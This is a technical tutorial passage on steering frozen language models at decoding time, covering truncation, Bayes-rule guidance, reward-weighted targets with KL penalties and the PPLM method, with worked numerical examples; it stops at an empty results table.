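# Steering language models at decoding time with classifiers and reward models

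## Frozen weights, next-token probabilities and the places where output can be steered

Decoding-time steering methods control what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers set in training. The model, called the base model, writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Steering methods alter these probabilities so that the finished text is more likely to have a wanted property, called the attribute, such as a positive tone, a given topic or an absence of insults.

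The usual alternative to steering is further training, which takes computing power and typically produces a new set of weights for each attribute. Steering keeps one base model and lets the user turn on, combine or strengthen controls during generation. It requires extra computation for each token, and the text tends to get worse as the steering gets stronger. Researchers built many of the standard methods between 2019 and 2021 on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 is long obsolete, but the same operations apply to any model that generates text token by token.

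### From prefix to next token

The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. From the prefix the base model computes logits, one score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The program draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

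Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens or more. Take one of five instead, and the prefix "The soup was":

| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 2 added to "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 3.0 | 57.3% | 83.1% | 73.1% | 62.9% | 38.3% |
| good | 2.0 | 21.1% | 11.2% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 14.1% |
| cold | 1.5 | 12.8% | 4.1% | 0 | 14.0% | 8.6% |
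| awful | 1.0 | 7.8% | 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 38.3% |
| Tuesday | −1.0 | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while beam search keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one overall. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that both methods lead to bland, repetitive text on GPT-2. Sampling from the full distribution has the opposite problem. Each unsuitable token is improbable, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of them, and together they come up often enough to make a passage incoherent.

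Truncation cuts this tail off. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales. But no single $k$ suits every prefix, because the number of reasonable continuations varies from one to hundreds. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the set grows and shrinks with the distribution. In the soup example, "hot" and "good" add up to only 78.4%, so $p = 0.9$ also keeps "cold". Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of language, which the model only approximates.

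The last column of the table shows the simplest form of steering. Suppose the attribute is a negative review. The guidance term, a quantity that favours some tokens over others, is 1 for "awful" and 0 for every other token, and the guidance weight that multiplies it is 2. The probability of "awful" rises from 7.8% to 38.3%, and the other probabilities fall in proportion. Adding the term to log-probabilities instead of logits gives the same result, because the two differ only by a constant that softmax cancels.

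The order of truncation and steering matters. If nucleus truncation at 0.9 is applied first, it removes "awful", and no finite bonus can bring it back. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) truncates first so that guidance cannot reintroduce tokens from the base model's unreliable tail. The drawback is that guidance can then only choose among tokens that were already likely under the base model.

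### Weights, hidden states and output probabilities

A developer who can change the weights has the most options. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on examples of the wanted text and raises the probability of their tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-reward responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. All three methods need gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the training objective. Researchers still separate methods that change the weights from methods that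 work around them, as *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) does with model optimization and refinement at inference.

A reward model gives a response a single score, and only the differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. An attribute classifier's output is easier to interpret because it estimates the probability that a text has the attribute, for example 0.9 that a review is positive. Either can supply the signal for steering a frozen language model.

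The signal can be applied inside the network to the hidden states, the vectors that the layers compute from the prefix on the way to the logits. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) shifts these vectors in the direction that raises a classifier's probability for the attribute, then computes new logits. The weights never change, but the user must have them loaded and must run gradients backwards through the model at each step, so the method can't be used with models available only through a company's programming interface (API).

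Steering the output probabilities requires less access to the model, because the user needs only the logits or log-probabilities for each next token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the full list, but users of hosted models get only part of it, and a smaller part than before. In 2021 Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 using the 100 most probable tokens at each step, because OpenAI's API returned no more. Bump.sh's *Create chat completion*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's API reference, lists a maximum of 20. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also work from 20 values per call in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. With this limit, guidance can reorder the 20 returned tokens but cannot compare the others.

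The same reference describes a second way to steer output, the logit bias. The user chooses tokens and gives each a number between −100 and 100, which the API adds to that token's logit before sampling. This commercial feature performs the operation shown in the last column of the soup table. Because the user fixes the numbers when sending the request, guidance that depends on the growing prefix would need a new request for every token.

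Access has tightened partly for security reasons. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* described an attack that recovers a model's last layer from these outputs, and according to the paper, OpenAI and Google both added defences after its disclosure. Reasoning models, which generate a long working-out before they answer, may offer no such access at all. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, and a user's post on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message refusing log-probabilities for reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. One forum post is thin evidence about the whole product range, but it is consistent with the official warning. With models this closed, developers can only generate several complete responses, score them and keep the best.

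### Word lists, discriminators and control codes

Adding a bonus to chosen tokens is older than GPT-2. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, built a poetry generator around a small recurrent network and gave its users sliders for style. For each candidate word $w$ the program computed

$$\text{score}(w) = \text{score so far} + \log P(w) + \sum_i w_i f_i(w)$$

where each $f_i$ is a feature of the word and $w_i$ its weight. There were eight features, among them sentiment, alliteration, word length and membership of a list of curse words. A word the user asked for got a bonus of 5, a banned word a penalty of 5. This is weighted decoding, and the sum at the end of the formula is already a guidance term with guidance weights. In 71% of 62 crowdsourced sessions, users gave at least one adjusted poem more stars than the default one. They were rating their own handiwork, but when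 18 other people compared the default poems with the reported best ones, their judgments agreed with the original rankings in 72% of cases.

The weakness is that the features describe single words, while most attributes belong to whole sentences. See, Roller and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem with a chatbot in *What makes a good conversation?*. They gave question words a bonus so that the chatbot would ask more questions, and it sometimes produced "What???????". Penalizing the same words discouraged harmless statements that contained one, such as "I'm learning how to knit". They also rewarded rare words to make replies less generic. For a user who was studying law, a weight of 3 kept the reply "That sounds like a lot of fun!" and added a sensible question. A weight of 7 produced a garbled remark about a "spiritual full time philosophy test", and a weight of 10 produced fragments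 of several languages. The weight at which replies stopped making sense varied between examples, so no single setting was safe for all of them.

Their alternative was conditional training, which gives the model the desired level of the attribute as an extra input during training. It controlled the use of rare words over a narrower range than weighted decoding but produced less nonsense. It failed to control repetition because the training data had too few repetitive examples. When it was used to keep replies on topic, the model learned only a weak link between the setting and the output. Weighted decoding worked both for controlling repetition and for keeping replies on topic.

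Another repair replaces the word list with discriminators, which are classifiers trained to tell good continuations from bad. In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018) added scores from four discriminators to the language model's log-probability during beam search. The discriminators covered repetition, contradiction, relevance and word choice. Because beam search has to compare unfinished texts, the team trained three of the four on prefixes. The contradiction discriminator scored only complete sentences, because the end of a sentence can easily reverse its meaning. On novels, crowdworkers preferred the result to plain beam search from the same language model in 47% of comparisons and preferred plain beam search in 32%.

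In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) went back to training, on a much larger scale. They trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text, with a control code such as "Reviews" or "Horror" in front of each sequence. The result is a class-conditional language model, which estimates $p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$ for each token $x_i$, given the prefix $x_{<i}$ and a code $c$. When prompted with "A knife", the model writes about a scream and a spider under the code "Horror", and writes a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under "Reviews". Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of a Google TPU, and, as Dathathri and colleagues point out, the codes have to be chosen in advance. Adding an attribute later generally requires more training. The amount of training required made it attractive to leave a large model unchanged and attach something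 small to it.

### Measuring control and its cost

A steering method has to produce the target attribute without ruining the text, so a single number is rarely enough to compare methods. The attribute is usually easier to score than the quality of the text. Researchers run a classifier over the output, preferably not the one that guided generation, since a method can score well by exploiting that classifier's quirks. Even an independent classifier can disagree sharply with people. For unsteered GPT-2 text, Dathathri and colleagues' external classifier found the target sentiment in 52.2% of samples, while human annotators found it in 19.3%. Much of the gap is probably due to neutral text, which a two-way classifier has to label positive or negative but the annotators could label "neither".

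The standard test for toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings taken from the web. Liu and colleagues took 10,000 non-toxic openings from it, generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and scored them with the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. They reported the highest score for each opening, averaged across openings, and the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. For unsteered GPT-2 Large, these figures were 0.527 and 52%. Both rise with the number of continuations, so they are comparable only between studies that generate the same number per opening. Liu and colleagues also warn that such classifiers rely on spurious features of the text, and they had people compare the outputs too. Continuations of 20 tokens are also too short to show much of the harm that builds up over a paragraph.

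Fluency is harder to measure. The common proxy is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under a scoring model. If every token in a text had probability one tenth, its perplexity would be 10. Repetitive text also has low perplexity because it is highly predictable, so a low value doesn't guarantee fluency. On GPT-2 Large, Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.50 for greedy text against 12.38 for human writing, and 73.66% of the greedy passages ended in a loop, against 0.28% of the human ones. They argue that generated text should match the perplexity of human text rather than minimize it. They scored generated text with the model that wrote it. Steering studies generally use another model, which avoids scoring a model's output with its own probabilities but doesn't solve the problem of repetition. Perplexity can also miss a loss of fluency.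 When Dathathri and colleagues steered sentiment through the hidden states, without picking the best of several samples, average perplexity stayed at about 42 while human fluency ratings fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a scale of 5.

Dividing the number of distinct n-grams (runs of $n$ tokens) by the length of the text gives Dist-n, which is low when the text repeats itself. "The soup was hot the soup was hot" has eight words and four distinct ones, so its Dist-1 score is 0.5. Random words would score close to 1, so Dist-n means little without a measure of fluency. It also depends on how much text is counted. Dathathri and colleagues note that CTRL's scores in their comparison were higher because they drew fewer samples from it. Human ratings are still the check on all of these metrics, but the samples are small and the scores noisy. Fluency ratings do not cover relevance, so Liu and colleagues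 asked separately whether a continuation followed from its prompt.

When the goal is human preference, researchers usually report the average reward together with the KL divergence from the base model. For one step, with base probabilities $p$ and steered probabilities $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

and for a whole response the expected values of the steps add up. A method that reaches a higher reward at the same KL has spent its departure from the base model better. The reward is itself only a model's estimate of what people like, and a response can score well for its length or its flattery. KL measures distance and is blind to direction. The bonus of 2 on "awful" moves the soup distribution by 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A bonus of 3 on "Tuesday" moves it by 0.34, and makes 18% of the sentences nonsense.

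## The exact target: weighting each token by what it is likely to lead to

In the soup example, someone had to choose which word got the bonus and how large the bonus was. If the aim is to give the base model's text an attribute and change nothing else about it, that aim determines both choices. It amounts to sampling from the texts the base model would have written, restricted to those that have the attribute. Bayes' theorem turns this restriction into an exact rule for weighting each token.

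### The rule for one token

Write $x_{<t}$ for the prefix, $v$ for a candidate next token and $a$ for the event that the finished text has the attribute. Then

$$p(v \mid x_{<t}, a) = p(v \mid x_{<t}) \, \frac{p(a \mid x_{<t}, v)}{p(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a program can ignore it, multiply each base probability by $p(a \mid x_{<t}, v)$ and rescale the results to sum to 1. In logarithms, the guidance term is $\log p(a \mid x_{<t}, v)$ and the guidance weight is exactly 1. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) builds a steering method directly on this rule, using a small classifier to estimate the extra factor from unfinished text. The rule is much older than language models. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves it for text that must obey a grammar and identifies it as a version of Doob's h-transform, a standard way of conditioning a random process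 on a later event.

When the rule is applied to every token of a text and the results are multiplied together, the numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next. What remains is

$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = p(x) \, \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(a)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability that an unsteered text has the attribute. The right-hand side is the target distribution, the distribution over whole texts that a steering method tries to sample from. If every text either has the attribute or lacks it, the target removes the texts that lack it and keeps the others in their original proportions. A text that was twice as likely as another before steering is still twice as likely afterwards.

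The factor $p(a \mid x_{<t}, v)$ is the probability that the finished text will have attribute $a$, averaged over everything the base model might write after $v$. Yang and Klein give an example from poetry, where the second line of a couplet had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed two syllables too early. Their program first generated "pretty", which doesn't rhyme with "fear", and then "clear" as the tenth syllable.

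A simpler way to sample from the target is to generate whole texts and discard those without the attribute. This needs no estimate of what each token is likely to lead to, but if one text in a thousand has the attribute, it takes a thousand attempts on average. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of attempts can double with every token of length, even if the target never more than doubles the probability of any single token. Choosing each token by the exact rule avoids these repeated attempts, provided the factor is available.

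### A two-token example

Suppose the base model starts a text with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4) and then writes an ending. The text ends well with probability 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B. Without steering, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 38% of texts end well.

The exact rule gives A a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. After rescaling, A has a probability of 16%. At the second step, bad endings have a factor of zero, so every text ends well. The KL divergence from the base model over both steps is 0.97 nats.

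The factor could instead come from a classifier that judges only the text so far. A is the nicer word, so the classifier scores it 0.7 and B 0.3. The weights become 0.42 and 0.12, and A's probability rises to 78%. If nothing steers the second step, only 26% of texts end well, fewer than with no steering. If the second step forces a good ending, success is certain again, but the KL divergence is 1.91 nats. Most of that comes from texts that start with A, where the sampler has to take an ending that the base model gave a probability of only 0.1.

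| How the first token is chosen | Probability of A | Success, ending unsteered | KL, good ending forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 60% | 38% | 1.47 nats |
| Exact factor | 16% | 69% | 0.97 nats |
| Classifier of the present text | 78% | 26% | 1.91 nats |
| Exact factor, squared | 2% | 78% | 1.07 nats |

Programs that force a model's output to follow a grammar make a milder form of the same mistake. They block any token that would make the text invalid and leave the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of strings of three random bits that must contain exactly one 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, and each should come up a third of the time. Either first bit can still lead to a valid string, so blocking changes nothing at that step. Half of the strings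 then start with 1, and 100 comes up half the time. The exact rule accounts for the fact that a string starting with 0 has two chances in four of ending up valid, while a string starting with 1 has only one in four. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) makes the general point that each step has to weigh how likely a token is to lead to a valid whole, which a check on the prefix cannot do. The error is small in the three-bit example, where blocking gives a KL divergence from the original model of 1.04 nats, compared with 0.98 for the exact rule. In the two-token example, leaving the first step alone gives 1.47 nats instead of 0.97.

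### Why exact conditioning is the cheapest way to certain success

No method that always succeeds can have a lower KL divergence than the exact rule. Let $q$ be any distribution that produces only texts with the attribute. For such a text the target probability is $p(x)/p(a)$, so $\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ splits into $\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x \mid a)}$ and $\log \frac{1}{p(a)}$. Averaging over the texts that $q$ produces gives

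$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid a)\big) + \log \frac{1}{p(a)}$$

The last term depends only on how common the attribute is in unsteered text. It is 0.97 nats for an attribute found in 38% of texts and 6.9 nats for one found in one text in a thousand. The other term is zero if $q$ is the target and positive otherwise. It measures how much a method has changed the relative probabilities of the successful texts, which cannot raise the success rate any further. For the classifier that judges the text written so far, this term is 0.94 nats.

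If the base model's own successful texts are bad, however, exact conditioning reproduces them faithfully.

### From attributes to rewards

Human preference rarely comes as a yes or no. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the base model's probability of the whole response and $\rho(y \mid x)$ for the steered one. The usual objective is to maximise

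$$\sum_y \rho(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \rho(y \mid x) \log \frac{\rho(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of KL divergence. This is also the objective of RLHF with a KL penalty. *EXACT* (2026) sets out the solution, which it credits to the 2023 paper on DPO. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivation introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $\rho(y \mid x)$ to zero:

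$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\rho(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\rho$ gives the base probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ times a constant, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes the constant:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Raising a response's reward by 1 multiplies its probability relative to any other response by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 for $\beta = 0.5$. Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing, because dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels it.

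To generate from this target one token at a time, a program needs the total weight of all the responses that a candidate token could lead to. Summing over them gives

$$\pi^*(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{V(x, y_{<t}, v)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where the expectation runs over the base model's own continuations of the prefix plus $v$. $V$ is the exact value function, and the exact guidance term is $V/\beta$. Rohatgi and colleagues use this form as the starting point for their analysis, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, derive it as a known result in reinforcement learning.

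Conditioning on an attribute is a special case. If the reward is $\beta \log p(a \mid y)$, then $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the probability that the finished text has the attribute. The expectation becomes $p(a \mid x, y_{<t}, v)$, and its logarithm, $V/\beta$, is the Bayes guidance term. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) gets the same result by giving success a reward of 0 and failure a reward of −1, then letting $\beta$ approach zero. The factor for failure, $e^{-1/\beta}$, vanishes, so only successful texts remain.

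With a larger $\beta$, the target keeps some failures, so both its success rate and its KL divergence are lower. In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, a failed text's weight is multiplied by 0.135. The sampler starts with A 29% of the time, 82% of texts end well, and the KL divergence is 0.41 nats. Applying the exact factor to the first token and leaving the ending unsteered gives a slightly higher KL divergence, 0.42 nats, and a success rate of only 69%. This result follows from the paper's identity. For any steered distribution, the objective equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the target, so any departure from the target lowers the objective.

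### Expected reward is not the exact value

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) omits the exponential inside the expectation and defines the value of an unfinished response as the average reward of the base model's continuations. This value is close to the exact one when $\beta$ is large, but when $\beta$ is small the two can rank tokens in opposite orders.

Zhou and colleagues construct a case with two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. Guidance by average reward favors the left branch, and more strongly as $\beta$ falls. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, the exact value of the right branch is 0.70, against 0.10 for the left. The exact value accounts for later steering, which can pick out the rare good ending, while the average reward is the expected reward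 if steering stops after this token.

They also compared the two kinds of guidance on mathematics problems, using Llama 3 models from 2024. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, the unsteered 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 69.1%. Guidance by average reward raised this to 77.8% with a KL divergence of 6.39, and their method reached a similar 78.4% with a much lower divergence of 2.65. The definition of value cannot explain all of the difference in KL, because their method also trains on text from the steered model and learns the whole distribution of rewards, while the baseline learns only an average.

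The exact value is well defined but impractical to compute for any real model. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple recursion that holds for any target of this kind. The exponentiated value of a prefix is the average of the exponentiated values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This is the sum that gave 38% in the two-token example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, looking 20 tokens ahead would mean averaging over about $10^{94}$ continuations. Methods therefore have to estimate the value, usually with a trained network. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes token-level reward guidance as a heuristic that is not guaranteed to sample from the target over whole responses.

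### What a guidance weight above 1 does

The derivation requires a guidance weight of exactly 1. Most methods still let users change the weight to control how strongly the text is steered. A weight of 2 squares the future factor. In the two-token example the weights become 0.6 × 0.01 and 0.4 × 0.64, and A's probability falls to 2%. Success was already certain because the ending is forced, so the larger guidance weight can't improve it and only raises the KL divergence from 0.97 to 1.07 nats. As the guidance weight grows without limit, A's probability approaches 0 and the KL divergence approaches 1.14 nats.

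A weight of 2 squares the average of $p(a \mid x)$ over continuations, whereas a stricter target over whole texts, proportional to $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)^2$, requires the average of the squares. In the example, each finished text either ends well or does not, so $p(a \mid x)$ is 1 or 0 and squaring it changes nothing. A would therefore still have a probability of 16% under the stricter target, while squaring the average lowers it to 2%.

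The reason is the rescaling after each token. Write $h$ for the future factor and $w$ for the guidance weight. Token-by-token guidance produces a whole text with probability

$$q(x) = \prod_t \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; h(x_{\le t})^w}{Z_t(x_{<t})}, \qquad Z_t(x_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})\; h(x_{<t}, v)^w$$

With $w = 1$ and an exact $h$, the normaliser $Z_t$ equals $h(x_{<t})$, so the intermediate values of $h$ cancel when the token probabilities are multiplied together. With any other weight, this cancellation generally fails. The probability of a text then includes a product of normalisers that differs from text to text, so a text gains or loses probability depending on the alternatives available at each step.

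Temperature has the same property, which *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves with the same argument about normalisers. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales, which differs from squaring the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose token a has probability 0.4 and only one possible ending, while token b has probability 0.6 and three equally likely endings. At temperature 0.5, the sampler picks token a 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts raises this to 57%, because token a leads to the single most probable text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that sharpening whole texts favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones. Sampling from the sharpened whole-text distribution is much harder, though. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling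 when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that the approximate samplers proposed for it fail to match that distribution with realistic amounts of compute.

The proper way to steer more strongly toward high reward is to lower $\beta$, which changes the target over whole responses in a known way. But the exact value function also depends on $\beta$, so doubling a guidance term computed for one $\beta$ does not give the term for half that $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the distribution of rewards that can follow a prefix. This distribution does not depend on $\beta$, so a single trained network can supply the value for a range of $\beta$ values.

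Yang and Klein chose not to use a weight. They noted that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant would be trivial but would depart from the Bayesian factorisation. Many others do set weights above 1, which can help when the predictor is weak. A classifier that sees only a few words is often uncertain, and its scores for different candidates are too close together. Suppose it gives A 0.32 and B 0.89, the square roots of the true values. With a weight of 1, the sampler picks A 35% of the time, and a weight of 2 restores the correct 16%. A real classifier's errors vary from prefix to prefix, so no single weight can correct them all, but if its scores are generally too close together, a weight above 1 moves them in the right direction.

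A heavy weight can also make up for steering that fails later. If the ending is unsteered, squaring the exact factor at the first token raises success from 69% to 78%, at a KL divergence of 0.80 nats instead of 0.42. A weight that would be wasted with a perfect predictor can therefore raise success with a poor one, so the right setting depends on the predictor, and users have to find it by trial and error.

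### Where practical methods miss the target

Practical methods deviate from the exact rule because they poorly estimate what each token will lead to, use an arbitrary weight, and consider too few candidate tokens.

Estimation errors matter more in longer texts. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a base model that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and an attribute that forbids *c*. The estimate is perfect except that it overrates any prefix ending in *a* by a small factor. If it overrates them by 10%, each letter is an *a* with probability 52.4% instead of the target's 50%. The difference is hardly noticeable over ten letters, but the average text of 10,000 letters contains 5,238 *a*'s, nearly five standard deviations above the target's 5,000. An estimate that lags one token behind is even worse. It is accurate about the text so far, but it provides no guidance because it gives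 every candidate for the next token the same value.

Errors in the value estimates do not always build up from token to token. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the estimates are consistent, meaning that the value of each prefix is the average of the values one token later, the final error is no larger than the error in the estimates. Such estimates are the exact values for a slightly different target. Training a network separately on many prefixes does not ensure this consistency. For that case, they propose a sampler that sometimes deletes its last token and tries again. If it can score finished texts exactly, it converges to the target even when its estimates for unfinished texts are off by a constant factor, but the number of steps grows at least as fast as the square of the length. Their language-model experiments used small models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, so how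 much computation the method needs for long responses from large models is still an open question.

The guidance weight amplifies these errors along with the signal. An estimate that is 10% too high becomes 21% too high at a weight of 2 and 159% too high at a weight of 10. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect on GSM8K. As they raised $1/\beta$, guidance by average reward moved the output rapidly away from the base model, until accuracy fell below that of unsteered text. Guidance by their own estimate of the exact value was more robust over the same range.

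Truncation is the easiest of the three errors to bound. Since $p(a \mid x_{<t}, v)$ cannot exceed 1, the exact rule can multiply a token's probability by at most $1/p(a \mid x_{<t})$. If 38% of continuations have the attribute without steering, no token's probability can rise by more than a factor of 2.6, and dropping tokens that together hold 0.1% of the base probability loses at most 0.26% of the target. The bound is much looser for a rare attribute. If only one continuation in a thousand qualifies, discarded tokens with a combined probability of 0.05% could hold half of the target. Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most probable tokens at each step and found that this worked well in practice, though they list it among the reasons their method cannot guarantee the attribute. Truncation could matter for a required rhyme, because the one word that fits may not be among the tokens kept.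 The risk is greater with the 20 tokens that a commercial API returns.

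## Changing hidden states with classifier gradients: PPLM

The exact rule requires the probability of the attribute for every candidate token. Running a classifier on each candidate would take tens of thousands of runs per step. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), by Dathathri and colleagues, instead uses the classifier's gradients to change the hidden states, which shifts the probabilities of all tokens at once.

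### Generating one token

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, and each of their layers turns every token of the prefix into two vectors, a key and a value. Programs cache these vectors to avoid recomputing them at every step. To process the newest token, a layer compares it with the cached keys and mixes the cached values according to how well the keys match. The model's predictions depend on the earlier text only through this cache, $H_t$, so changing the cache alters what the model writes next, even though the words of the prefix stay the same.

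PPLM starts each step with a change $\Delta H_t$ of zero. It runs the base model forward, computes the attribute model's log-probability for the attribute $a$, and runs backward through the network to get $D$, the gradient of that log-probability with respect to $\Delta H_t$. Then it updates the change:

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{D}{\lVert D \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the formula normalises the gradient. With $\gamma = 1$, which PPLM uses for sentiment, every step has the same length however steep the gradient is. PPLM repeats the update 3 to 10 times. Each update also includes a second gradient, weighted by 0.01, to reduce the KL divergence between the changed and unchanged next-token distributions.

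A forward pass with the changed cache then gives a new distribution $\tilde p$. PPLM combines it with the base model's distribution $p$ by a weighted geometric mean:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{Z}\, \tilde p_i^{\,g}\, p_i^{\,1-g}$$

where $g$ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. In logarithms this is $\log p_i + g \log(\tilde p_i / p_i)$ plus a constant, so the guidance term is $\log(\tilde p_i / p_i)$ and the guidance weight is $g$. The fusion mainly holds back tokens that the base model considers nearly impossible. Suppose the gradient steps raise two tokens to 20%, one from 1% and the other from one in a million. With $g = 0.9$, and before rescaling, the first falls back to 14.8% and the second to 5.9%.

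Finally, PPLM samples a token from the 10 most probable and repeats the process with the longer prefix. The attribute model can also rank finished passages. In the experiments, the program generated 10 passages at a time, discarded those whose low Dist scores indicated repetition, and kept those with the highest attribute probability.

Dathathri and colleagues present PPLM as a way of sampling from the target distribution, $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$. They took the idea from an approximate version of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin sampler. The exact sampler follows a gradient, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects each move so that the samples come from the target. PPLM's update has neither the noise nor the rejection step, so its output is not guaranteed to follow the target. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), which adds a vector to the last hidden state, notes that changes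 of this kind cannot produce the target distribution in general. The same limit applies to PPLM. The GPT-2 in its experiments computes about 50,000 logits from a last hidden state of about 1,000 numbers, so it cannot produce most combinations of logits.

### Two attribute models

The simpler attribute model is a bag of words, a list of words that signal a topic. The list for "space" has 18 entries, among them "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". The log-probability of the topic is the logarithm of the total probability that the base model gives to the listed words:

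$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_i p_{t+1}[w_i]$$

Steering with a word list requires no training. Because PPLM changes hidden states, it also raises the probability of related words outside the list. In one passage steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. A fixed bonus on the listed words would have lowered the probability of both unlisted words.

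Topic words should appear only occasionally, so when PPLM steers with a word list, it normalises by the largest gradient so far instead of the current one. This keeps the changes small where a topic word would not fit. It also changes only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, because this produced more fluent text.

For attributes that a word list cannot capture, such as sentiment, the attribute model is a classifier with a single linear layer. Its input is the average of the base model's hidden states over the text, and it has about 1,000 parameters per attribute. The team trained the sentiment classifier on movie reviews. The classifier evaluates the next token using the hidden state that follows it, but gradients cannot pass through the random sampling of that token. PPLM instead feeds the base model an average of all the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens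 at the model's input), weighted by each token's probability. This estimate is biased, according to the paper.

### What the gradients and the ranking each contribute

The experiments used the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 and compared four variants: plain sampling, ranking alone, gradients alone, and both together. For topics, the team generated 420 passages per variant from seven word lists and 20 openings, such as "The issue focused on". For sentiment, they generated 90 per variant from 15 openings, such as "The chicken". Three annotators compared each pair of passages and chose the one that better matched the attribute, or "both" or "neither", and the majority decided. Annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

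| Variant | Topic match | Fluency, topic | Sentiment accuracy | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
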